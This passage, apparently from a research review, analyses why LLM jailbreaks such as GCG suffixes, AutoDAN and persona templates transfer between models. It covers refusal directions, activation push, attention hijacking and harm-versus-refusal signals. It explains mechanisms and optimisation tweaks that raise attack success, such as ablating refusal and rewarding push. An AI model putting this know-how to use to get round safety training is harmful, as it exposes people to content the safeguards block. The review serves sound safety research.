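These percentages come from 50 requests, so 12% means six of them. Six successes in 10,000 attempts could produce that figure, though there may have been many more. GCG's failure on GPT-4 in the 2023 comparison is therefore compatible with this result, since a suffix that works once in 1,000 attempts would probably not have worked in 180. Rare successes matter for an attacker who can make 200 attempts, but they complicate the comparison between readable and unreadable prompts. The 12% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, while AutoDAN's 29.4% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

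Kumar and colleagues also gave AdvPrompter 200 attempts per request, and it succeeded on only 4% of requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The unreadable suffixes did better here, but the conditions were again unequal, because AdvPrompter had trained against one source model, Vicuna-13B, while AmpleGCG-Plus had data from four. AdvPrompter is also an imperfect representative of readable prompts, since Kumar and colleagues found that its suffixes for Llama-2 could still look unnatural.

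A method's transfer rate can vary widely between tests. In the figures that Li and colleagues reprint, AdvPrompter succeeded on 38.5% of requests to GPT-4, almost ten times its rate on GPT-4o here. The two tests used different target models, requests and judges.

The genetic AutoDAN of Liu, Xu and colleagues, another readable method, did even worse. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak, and in results cited by Kumar and colleagues, its prompts from Vicuna-7B never worked on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They failed even with a lenient judge, although the number of attempts may have been small. OpenAI had probably seen many prompts of this type by then and may have trained its models to refuse them. If so, a readable prompt's resemblance to known jailbreaks could hurt its transfer.

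### Suffix tests in 2026

Newer searches have improved the transfer of unreadable suffixes. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, optimized suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, using 20 HarmBench requests, and tested them on 200 requests. Standard GCG succeeded on 44.8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 43.3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their method, which spreads the same kind of search over several shorter runs, succeeded on 56.7% and 80.5%, respectively.

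This seems to contradict Meade and colleagues, who found no consistent transfer of suffixes from Llama-2. The difference may be partly because Xiao and colleagues report raw success rates without subtracting how often each target answers with no suffix. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 33.5% of plain requests. If the later version was similar, standard GCG added only about ten points. That baseline is far too low to explain the newer method's 80.5%, so its suffixes almost certainly did transfer to GPT-3.5.

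Transfer was still uneven. With the newer method, success ranged from 93.2% on Mistral-7B to 7.2% on Gemma-7B, one of the models on which Meade and colleagues had found no gain. The new search raised success on Llama-2 itself from 43.7% to 78.7%, but only raised it from 73.8% to 75.0% on Vicuna-7B.

Xiao and colleagues compare their method only with suffix searches that have no readability requirement, so their results don't show whether a readable prompt would do better on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from a 2025 family. Hu and colleagues' readable prompts worked for nearly every request, but on GPT-4o and with 30 attempts per request. Zhu and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues tested readable and unreadable prompts side by side, but on no models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3. Developers have retrained their models many times since, which could have weakened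 one kind of prompt more than the other.

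## What predicts whether a jailbreak transfers?

Transfer rates range from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the prompt, the models and the number of attempts. Two studies looked for factors associated with successful transfer in open models, whose internal activity anyone can record. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that unreadable suffixes transfer when they move a model's internal state away from a pattern associated with refusal. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied a collection of mostly readable jailbreaks and found that strong ones transfer between models that represent ordinary text similarly.

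### The refusal direction

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. We can treat such a list as a position in a space with one dimension per number, so the difference between two activations has a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

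$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i^{\text{harmful}}$ is the activation for the $i$th of $n$ harmful instructions, $\mathbf{a}_j^{\text{harmless}}$ is the activation for the $j$th of $m$ harmless ones, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal direction. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for $\mathbf{v}$, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

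Adding $\mathbf{v}$ to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Subtracting the part of each activation that points along $\mathbf{v}$ made the models answer many harmful requests that they had previously refused. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

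The effect of removing the refusal direction varied by model and system prompt. On HarmBench requests, the success rate rose from 7.0% to 79.2% on Qwen 7B, but only from 0% to 22.6% on Llama-2-7B with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Without that prompt, Llama-2-7B reached 79.9%. At least one model could therefore still refuse by some other means when its instructions called for it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal instead of a single one, though steering a model with any of them had much the same effect. Arditi and colleagues warn that their direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

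They also tested how a GCG suffix affects activations along the refusal direction $\mathbf{v}$. In the small model Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests produced activations that pointed strongly along $\mathbf{v}$, and adding random text of the same length as the suffix made little difference. Adding a working suffix brought the activations close to those for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A suffix could work this way without carrying any meaning, but the test covered only one suffix in one model.

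### How far a suffix pushes the model

Ball and colleagues extended this test to 40,000 suffixes. On each of four open models (Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B), they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. A language model judged the replies, and its labels agreed with a human check on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

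They describe each trial with three measurements. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activation at the end of the plain request and $\mathbf{a}'$ the activation after the suffix is added.

- Refusal connectivity is $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}$, which is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{v}$, which is how much the suffix reduces that activation.
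- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all the other directions, at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction were $(1,0)$. A request produces the activation $(4,1)$, and adding a suffix changes it to $(1,3)$. The refusal connectivity is 4, the first number before the suffix is added. The push is the drop in the first number, $4-1=3$, and the orthogonal shift is the change in the second number, $3-1=2$.

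Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to estimate the odds of success from all three measurements together. Each coefficient below is the change in the log odds when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. The last row gives the marginal $R^2$, the share of variation in outcomes that the measurements account for.

| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
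| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Marginal $R^2$ | 0.688 | 0.495 | 0.592 | 0.194 |

Push had the largest effect on transfer for every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more. On Qwen, the regression predicts that an average suffix has about a 3% chance of working on an average request. With push one standard deviation above average, the chance is about 39%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same increase in push raises the chance only from about 0.14% to 0.41%, because almost nothing transferred well to that model.

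Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret. On its own, it had a significant effect only on Vicuna, and it became important for Qwen and Llama-2 only alongside push. This is probably because success depends on where the activation ends up. A push of 3 takes a request from 4 to 1, but it takes a request that starts at 6 only to 3, which is still some way into refusal. Orthogonal shift was associated with higher success on all four models when it was the only measurement, but the sign of its effect varied once push was in the regression. Suffixes that move the activation a long way seem to move it in several directions at once, so the shift's apparent effect may have come from the push.

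Measuring the push requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached and reading its state just before it replies. By then the model has largely settled whether it will refuse, so a measure of refusal is likely to be related to the reply. Someone who can measure the push on a target model could also just read the reply. The regression is therefore more useful as evidence about how transferable suffixes work than as a tool for picking them in advance.

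There is less evidence on transfer between models. When suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B were tried on Qwen, push (1.34) and refusal connectivity (−1.26) had effects similar to those found within a single model. No measurement was significant in the opposite direction, because there were too few successes to analyse. Suffixes transferred better from the more resistant model to the weaker one than the other way round.

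Because a regression can't show cause, Ball and colleagues also tried two interventions. They changed GCG's objective on Llama-3.2-1B to reward push as well as a compliant opening, and the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting. Rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, although that is only 29 successes against 53. They tried six settings for each intervention, and the strongest settings did worse than plain GCG, so some of the gain may come from picking the best result. The gain from rewarding push is unlikely to be all luck, though, because it rests on 40,000 trials per setting.

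The other intervention was to reword the requests. Rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2-1B, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in success on either model.

### Does it help if the requests are similar?

Ball and colleagues found that a suffix optimized for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another when the two requests had similar meanings. They measured similarity both with the target model's own activations and with a separate model built to compare sentences. Similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in transfer on every model (marginal $R^2$ between 0.000 and 0.048). The particular suffix and the particular request mattered far more.

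They take this as a sign that the geometry of suffix activations is only loosely tied to linguistic form. But the measurement covers only the meaning of the requests, not the meaning of the attack text. Suppose a suffix worked because the model read it as an instruction to reply in verse. That instruction could apply to any request, so the suffix would transfer about equally well to similar and dissimilar ones, and the regression would look the same. A suffix that worked as pure noise could produce the same pattern. The comparison also included only harmful requests, which limits how different any two of them could be.

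*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023), an older study, examined the attack text. It found that a few nonsense strings that made GPT-2 write offensive or false text had activations close to those of the text they were optimized to produce. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the result concerns how gibberish steers a model, not how it gets past refusal.

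### Do readable prompts work the same way?

Every optimized prompt in the study by Ball and colleagues was an unreadable GCG suffix. The rewording test comes closest to readable jailbreaks because the rewordings could place the request in a hypothetical scenario, but every reworded request still had a GCG suffix.

Other work suggests that readable jailbreaks also weaken a model's refusal signals. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports this for every method it tested, including ones that use fictional scenes, though the effect was smaller for GCG on Llama-2-7B. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) split activations into separate features and found that those linked to refusal dropped sharply when a readable jailbreak succeeded but hardly changed when it failed. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) derived a direction from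 one type of jailbreak and used it to steer a model away from compliance. This also prevented other types from succeeding, which suggests that they share a component.

These three results show that readable and unreadable jailbreaks affect refusal in similar ways, but they don't test whether a readable prompt with a larger push is more likely to work on another model. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) is more relevant because it uses a detector of refusal signals to guide a search for readable prompts, then tries those prompts on other models. However, it compares the guided search with the ordinary one, so it wouldn't show whether push predicts which prompts transfer.

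A strong push may also be harder to achieve with readable text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search for suffixes that suppress refusal, during which a language model rewrote the suffix as coherent text. This generally worked less well than leaving the suffix unreadable. The same step had worked well when the aim was to make the model reply in German, an instruction that is easy to put into words. Li and colleagues had more success translating whole jailbreaks into prose, but they did so after the search had finished.

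### Strong jailbreaks and similar models

Angell and colleagues asked what makes two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They applied a published set of 33 tactics, including personas, appeals to authority, ciphers and two kinds of ready-made GCG suffix, to every one of 313 harmful requests. They ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

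Each model replied to each prompt ten times, and a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of the ten scores. It counts as successful on a target if its best score reaches 0.5. Repeating the prompts mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model's replies ranged from 0 to 1.

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, then did the same in the other model. They divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share 60 neighbours, together they contain 140, and the similarity is $60/140\approx0.43$. The method compares activations only within each model, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions. Because the prompts are harmless,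 the score doesn't depend directly on how each model handles refusal.

They then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). Their statistic is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than a prompt that failed. It is 0.5 if the source scores predict no better than chance and 1 if they predict perfectly. Across 380 ordered pairs of models, highly similar pairs never had a low value, but some less similar pairs had a high one, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. Similarity and this statistic were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

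This finding covers readable tactics, which the suffix study did not, but Angell and colleagues pool them with the ciphers and the GCG suffixes, so we can't tell whether similarity matters more for one kind of jailbreak. Safety training is also a confounder. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 resemble each other partly because they come from one company, which probably also gave them similar safety training. Such models might break on the same prompts because they learned to refuse the same things.

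### Making two models more alike

If similarity causes transfer, making two models more similar should increase it. Angell and colleagues tested this with distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the replies of another, the teacher. The student was the source model for the jailbreaks and the teacher was the target. They trained the student only on the teacher's replies to harmless instructions and some of the student's own earlier refusals, included so that it would keep refusing plainly harmful requests.

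The experiment covered three teacher-student pairs of models from different families. Similarity rose most with Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer from student to teacher increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes optimized on the student.

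This is better evidence of cause than the comparison of 20 models, since the student never saw how the teacher handles a harmful request. But the measure of transfer averages over the prompts that are strong on the student, and training changes which prompts those are. If the extra refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong, and those would transfer better to any model. Training a student to imitate an unrelated third model would show how much of the gain comes from this. Angell and colleagues report that distilling between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, but that is a different control. They also note that three pairs and one training setup are a limited test, and that the gains in transfer don't closely track the gains in similarity.

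### A flaw in the representations or in the safety training?

Angell and colleagues attribute the success of jailbreaks to a deeper flaw in how models represent text, one that different models share, and not just to safety training failing to generalize. Because further training of the model may not remove this flaw, they recommend external safeguards such as separate classifiers.

The main alternative to shared representations is mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this explanation, safety training misses some of the situations that a model can handle. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't separate them well. If two models represented fictional settings in the same way, and the safety training of both consisted only of plainly worded requests, both would fail on the same fictional prompts. Similarity would predict transfer perfectly.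 Shared representations would explain why both models had the gap in the same place, but the gap itself would come from the training, and a broader set of refusals might close it.

A cleaner test holds the safety training fixed and changes what came before it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this with 150 models of one billion parameters. They started from 25 sets of pretraining data, each with three separate pretraining runs, and put every resulting model through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then gave all the models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, mostly readable, and measured how far any two models broke on the same ones. These are the average correlations, after a correction for random variation in the replies:

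| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

The three figures differ, so the content of the safety training does not alone decide which jailbreaks work. A new pretraining run noticeably changed the pattern, even on identical data. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the best one for a given model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a repeat of the safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. The gap between the first two rows was almost unchanged when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in one stage of training with other public data (0.178 against 0.175).

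This favours Angell and colleagues to some extent, since pretraining is where a model acquires most of its representations. *One Leak Away* (2025) is also consistent with their view. It found that detectors trained on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat predicted with about 75% accuracy or better whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version of the model. But mismatched generalization could also explain the results, if the same safety lessons generalize differently in different models and so leave different gaps. The results also complicate the idea of a flaw common to all models. In Chang and colleagues' study, much of the agreement between unrelated models comes from templates and requests that work almost everywhere. When they removed those effects from one group of prompts, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so whether a particular template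 works with a particular request depends heavily on the run.

The models tested are tiny by current standards, and the automated judge missed many refusals, though two of the researchers labeled responses from four models themselves and found a similar gap. If the pattern holds for larger models, a prompt optimized on one open model is partly fitted to chance features of a single training run.

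## Is a jailbreak a failure of meaning or of tokens?

Calling a jailbreak a semantic failure can mean any of three things:

- The attack works through what its text says. A persona prompt, for example, succeeds because the model takes on the persona.
- The attack survives rewording, so another text with the same meaning would work about as well.
- The attack changes the model's judgement, so the model treats a harmful request as harmless.

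Each of these can be true without the others. A security guard might let a stranger into a building because he mistakes her for an employee, or because a fire alarm distracts him from checking her badge. Both are security failures, but he misjudges who she is only in the first case.

One of Wei and colleagues' handwritten jailbreaks stopped working when they reversed its rules, which is some evidence that such prompts work through their meaning. Paraphrasing defeated most of the GCG suffixes that Ji and colleagues tested, but it also weakened the readable jailbreaks, so these seem to depend partly on their wording.

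### Does the model still detect the harm?

To test whether a jailbreak changes a model's judgement, we need a measure of that judgement that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on the activations of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Before replying, a chat model reads a few formatting markers that close the user's message and open the reply. When Zhao and colleagues left these markers out, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3. This suggests that the models partly settle on refusal while reading the markers, so the researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last marker.

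At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations from the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the message, the activations for these mistakes were mostly closer to the average that matched the request's true harmfulness, but at the last marker they were closer to the average that matched the model's behaviour.

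This gives a harm signal for any activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the end of the message:

$$s(\mathbf{h})=\cos(\mathbf{h},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}})-\cos(\mathbf{h},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}})$$

The two $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ terms are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and $\cos$ measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues average $s$ over all layers. A positive value means the model represents the request as harmful. The refusal signal is calculated the same way at the last marker, using the averages for refused and accepted requests.

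The two signals can disagree on ordinary prompts. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "sever" one's employment, apparently because of the verb. In Llama-2, the harm signal was low for harmless requests that the model refused. An alarming word can therefore trigger a refusal even when the harm signal follows the meaning of the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harm signal affects the model's judgement. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Pushing the activations for a harmless request in the harmful direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

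The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction represents something like harm. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that refusal is separate, because "No" is a typical refusal word and a push toward refusal could produce it whether or not the model represented the question as harmful. The researchers also applied the refusal push to the whole prompt but the harm push only to the part before the question, since the refusal push had little effect when applied to that part alone.

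### Which tactics change the judgement?

Zhao and colleagues then applied both signals to three kinds of jailbreak: GCG suffixes, ready-made templates such as personas, and persuasion, which rewrites the request itself to make it sound reasonable. The table shows how often, in percent, the harm signal was still positive when the model complied. The last column covers harmful requests that the model answered without any jailbreak.

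| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasion | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 | 54.6 |

GCG suffixes suppressed refusal but almost never changed the model's judgement that a request was harmful. Templates did the same on the two Llama models, but on Qwen2 the harm signal missed almost half of them. It also missed almost half of the plain harmful requests that Qwen2 answered, so the misses may reflect a weakness in the signal on Qwen2 more than an effect of templates. Persuasion changed the judgement in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

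These results partly reflect what each attack does to the original request. The example template that Zhao and colleagues print ends with the request word for word, and they measure the harm signal there. Their persuasion example replaces the request with a hypothetical exercise about improving defences. This is milder than the original, so a lower harm signal could be accurate for the new text. In that case, the model would have represented the prompt's harmfulness correctly and still written a harmful reply.

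The harm signal may also tend to classify unfamiliar text as harmful. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, the Llama-2 version correctly classified only 35.3% of the safe messages. Jailbreaks are also unfamiliar text, so some of the 100% scores on Llama-2 could come from this bias. Zhao and colleagues compare the jailbreaks with harmful requests that the models refused. Harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates would be a better control, because they would show how much of the signal comes from the attack text.

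Still, a general-purpose attack could plausibly have reason to target refusal. In Qwen2, the refusal directions for different kinds of harm were very similar, while the harm directions varied more. For the hate, harassment and violence category, the average similarity to other categories was 0.89 for refusal and 0.6 for harm. It would therefore be easier for a suffix that has to work on every kind of request to suppress one common refusal signal than to disguise many kinds of harm.

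### How GCG suffixes crowd out the request

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes prevent refusal if they don't disguise the request. They traced the suffixes' effect through Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. They made 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality, which was above 2% for most of the suffixes and 20% to 60% for the strongest.

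At each layer of a language model, attention passes information between tokens by adding contributions from earlier tokens to each token's activation. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting markers before the reply. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed, even when the researchers forced the reply to begin with an agreeing word. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made a difference.

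In the reverse test, the researchers took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed version of the same request, and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful prompt to the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then succeeded. The suffix therefore acts mainly on the markers, where Zhao and colleagues also found the refusal signal.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes there, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let $\mathbf{y}_i$ be the contribution of token $i$ to the last marker at a given layer, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the sum of all contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

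$$D_T=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{y}_i\right)\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}$$

A group's dominance score is its share of the total contribution, counting only the part that points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the suffix contributes $(3,2)$, the request $(0,1)$ and everything else $(1,-1)$. The total is $(4,2)$, and its squared length is 20. The suffix scores $(12+4)/20=0.8$, and the request and the rest score $2/20=0.1$ each. The scores always add up to 1, so the suffix's score can rise only if the combined score of the rest of the prompt falls.

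Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 100 GCG suffixes with other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests. The other text included random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions, an order to begin with something harmless like a greeting, and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded a compliant opening. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreak. In successful GCG attacks, the request contributed very little.

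The comparison with style instructions matters most for the question of meaning. A style instruction works through its meaning, and the model has to attend to it to follow it. If GCG suffixes were just garbled instructions of this kind, we might expect them to have similar dominance scores. Their scores are much higher, which suggests that they do something more. However, the scores measure only how much a suffix contributes, so part of that contribution could still come from an instruction that the model recognizes. The comparison also included only one type of handwritten jailbreak and no readable optimized prompts such as AutoDAN's.

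More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, so dominance at that layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality rankings. The pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful jailbreaks. When they weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the markers, the success rate on a test set of GCG prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2, and from 60% to 24% on the larger Llama-3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two points.

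This mechanism explains why the model could still register the harm. The model has already processed the harmful request by the time it reads the markers, but little of that information reaches the point where refusal forms. The mechanism also explains why one suffix can work on many unrelated requests, since a suffix can crowd out a request whatever its subject. But the two studies used different models. A direct test would measure the harm signal and the suffix's dominance on the same prompts.

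### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Readable and unreadable jailbreaks might reach the refusal mechanism in different ways but have the same effect on it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested four kinds of attack on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B: GCG, PAIR, the genetic AutoDAN of Liu, Xu and colleagues, and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. For each kind, they averaged the change in activation from the plain request to the jailbreak across the prompts that succeeded. With every attack, the average change pointed away from refusal far more than chance would predict.

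Yu and colleagues then ran the attacks but reset the refusal part of the activation to its average value for plain harmful requests. This stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, whichever method had produced them. They conclude that removing this feature is a general mechanism of jailbreaks.

However, the reset would probably also stop attacks that work in other ways. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so setting the feature to the level of a harmful request might cause a refusal whatever the attack had changed. The shift in activations is better evidence, but the average is less reliable for some attacks. The genetic AutoDAN succeeded on only about 2% of requests to Llama-3 in later tests, so its average on that model probably comes from a few prompts.

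*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, a NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, seems to contradict the idea of a general mechanism. Kirch, Field and Casper applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on Gemma 7B, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which prompts would succeed. A linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the activations, was right 93% of the time, and a nonlinear one 87%. When they tested the probes on an attack method left out of training, average accuracy fell to 64% and 59% respectively, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different nonlinear features of the prompt.

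The probe's accuracy may have dropped simply because it had learned which methods usually work. The best method, which puts several invented dialogues before the request, succeeded 83% of the time, while the median success rate was 4%. A probe could therefore score well by identifying a prompt's method and predicting that method's usual result. In the held-out test, every prompt used the same unfamiliar method and half succeeded, so this shortcut would do no better than chance. The poor transfer could mean that the methods work through different mechanisms, or that the probe never learned the mechanism.

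Kirch and colleagues have better evidence that the nonlinear probe learned something real. Using it to alter the model's activations raised the jailbreak success rate from 17% to 74%, while using the linear probe raised it to 26%. Altering the activations in the opposite direction reduced the rate to 6% with the nonlinear probe and 12% with the linear one. But the nonlinear method adjusts the activations in many small steps, while the linear one adds a fixed push, so part of the difference may come from the procedure. The nonlinear probe was also slightly worse at predicting success, which is odd if jailbreaks mainly depend on nonlinear features.

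An expanded version of the study by Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) covers five models and finds the same poor transfer on all but one, a Mistral model described as not safety-tuned. If a model has little tendency to refuse, the success of any attack may depend on the same things, such as how dangerous the request is. That would explain why the probes transferred better on this model, and it suggests that attacks differ partly because of how they interact with safety training.

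The two findings may be compatible. Yu and colleagues describe what successful attacks have in common on average, while Kirch and colleagues look for what separates successes from failures. Attacks that always weaken the refusal signal, but only sometimes enough to succeed, could produce both results. Both groups used Gemma 7B, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement, but they may have taken measurements at different tokens. Kirch and colleagues read the last token of the instruction, while Yu and colleagues describe their position as the point where the model decides whether to refuse. If that point comes after the formatting markers, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the signals at the two positions would differ.

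Yu and colleagues also found attacks that the refusal feature does not fully explain. After they trained Llama-3 to refuse without relying on that feature, some GCG suffixes still worked by getting the model to switch to Italian or slang. Changing the language is one of the oldest handwritten tactics, so even if most attacks share a mechanism, some may still work through what the text says.

### A readable jailbreak that depended on one word

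A readable jailbreak prompt may work for reasons other than its meaning. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes a search for short additions to a request that would move a model's activations from the region associated with refusal to the region associated with acceptance. The search did not require readable text, but about a third of the very short additions for Llama-3.2 1B contained a coherent phrase. In one example from *Subspace Rerouting*, a post about the work, removing the single word "gracefully" made the jailbreak fail.

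A person would see little difference between the two versions. Asking someone to do a harmful thing gracefully doesn't make it less harmful, so the word's meaning seems unlikely to matter much to the model's judgement. The prompt probably needed this token in this position to move the activations far enough. Someone who saw only the finished prompt could easily have mistaken it for a polite or safety-minded tactic.

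This is one example, and the post gives no rate for such failures. The search had also selected the exact wording because it worked, so almost any edit was likely to make it worse. The same is true of AutoDAN's readable prompts, so the example is a useful warning about them.

Another example from the same work is less convincing. Two additions for Qwen2.5 1.5B differed only in an adjective describing how long the output should be, and only one of them worked. One of the model's attention heads focused on the harmful word in the request when the attack failed, and on a harmless word in the addition when it succeeded. This is the same kind of hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured, but in a readable phrase. However, the two adjectives have opposite meanings, so the swap changed both the tokens and the meaning. The post also describes the model as so poorly aligned that almost any change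 seems to break it.

The meaning of these short additions clearly has some effect. One mentioned a fictional wizard, and the model replied in the wizard's voice. Words such as "responsibly", "ethical" and "simulation" also appeared repeatedly. Winninger and colleagues were not looking for these themes, and their search did not reward fluent text, so the results give some support to the idea that optimizers tend to find familiar tactics. However, they had located the regions of refusal and acceptance by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites, such as one about protecting a database instead of breaking into it. A search toward the harmless side of that comparison could pick up responsible-sounding words from the examples.

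Single words can also trigger refusal. When Winninger and colleagues searched instead for the words that most strongly activate the refusal direction, they found slurs and words for malicious things. This result, like Llama-3's refusal of a harmless request because it contained the word "sever", suggests that refusal is partly a reaction to vocabulary. If so, an attack could succeed by replacing or outweighing a few words, even if its text reads like an argument.

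### An experiment that would separate meaning from tokens

A clear test would change one thing at a time. Researchers would start with jailbreaks that work on a given model, including handwritten prompts, readable optimized prompts and unreadable suffixes. They would keep the harmful request the same and make two new versions of the text around it.

One version of the prompt would keep the meaning but use different words. Several people would rewrite the text, and others would check that each rewrite still says the same thing and uses the same tactic. The other version would reorder the original words to change the meaning. For example, "Reply as a poet would, not as a lawyer" could become "Reply as a lawyer would, not as a poet". Both versions should be about as readable as the original, so that differences in fluency don't explain the results.

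The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented success rates in percent:

| Original | New words, same meaning | Same words, new meaning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 10 | The attack works through its meaning |
| 60 | 10 | 55 | The attack works through particular words, whatever they say together |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | The attack needs both, or depends on the exact string |
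| 60 | 55 | 55 | Almost any added text of this kind would work |

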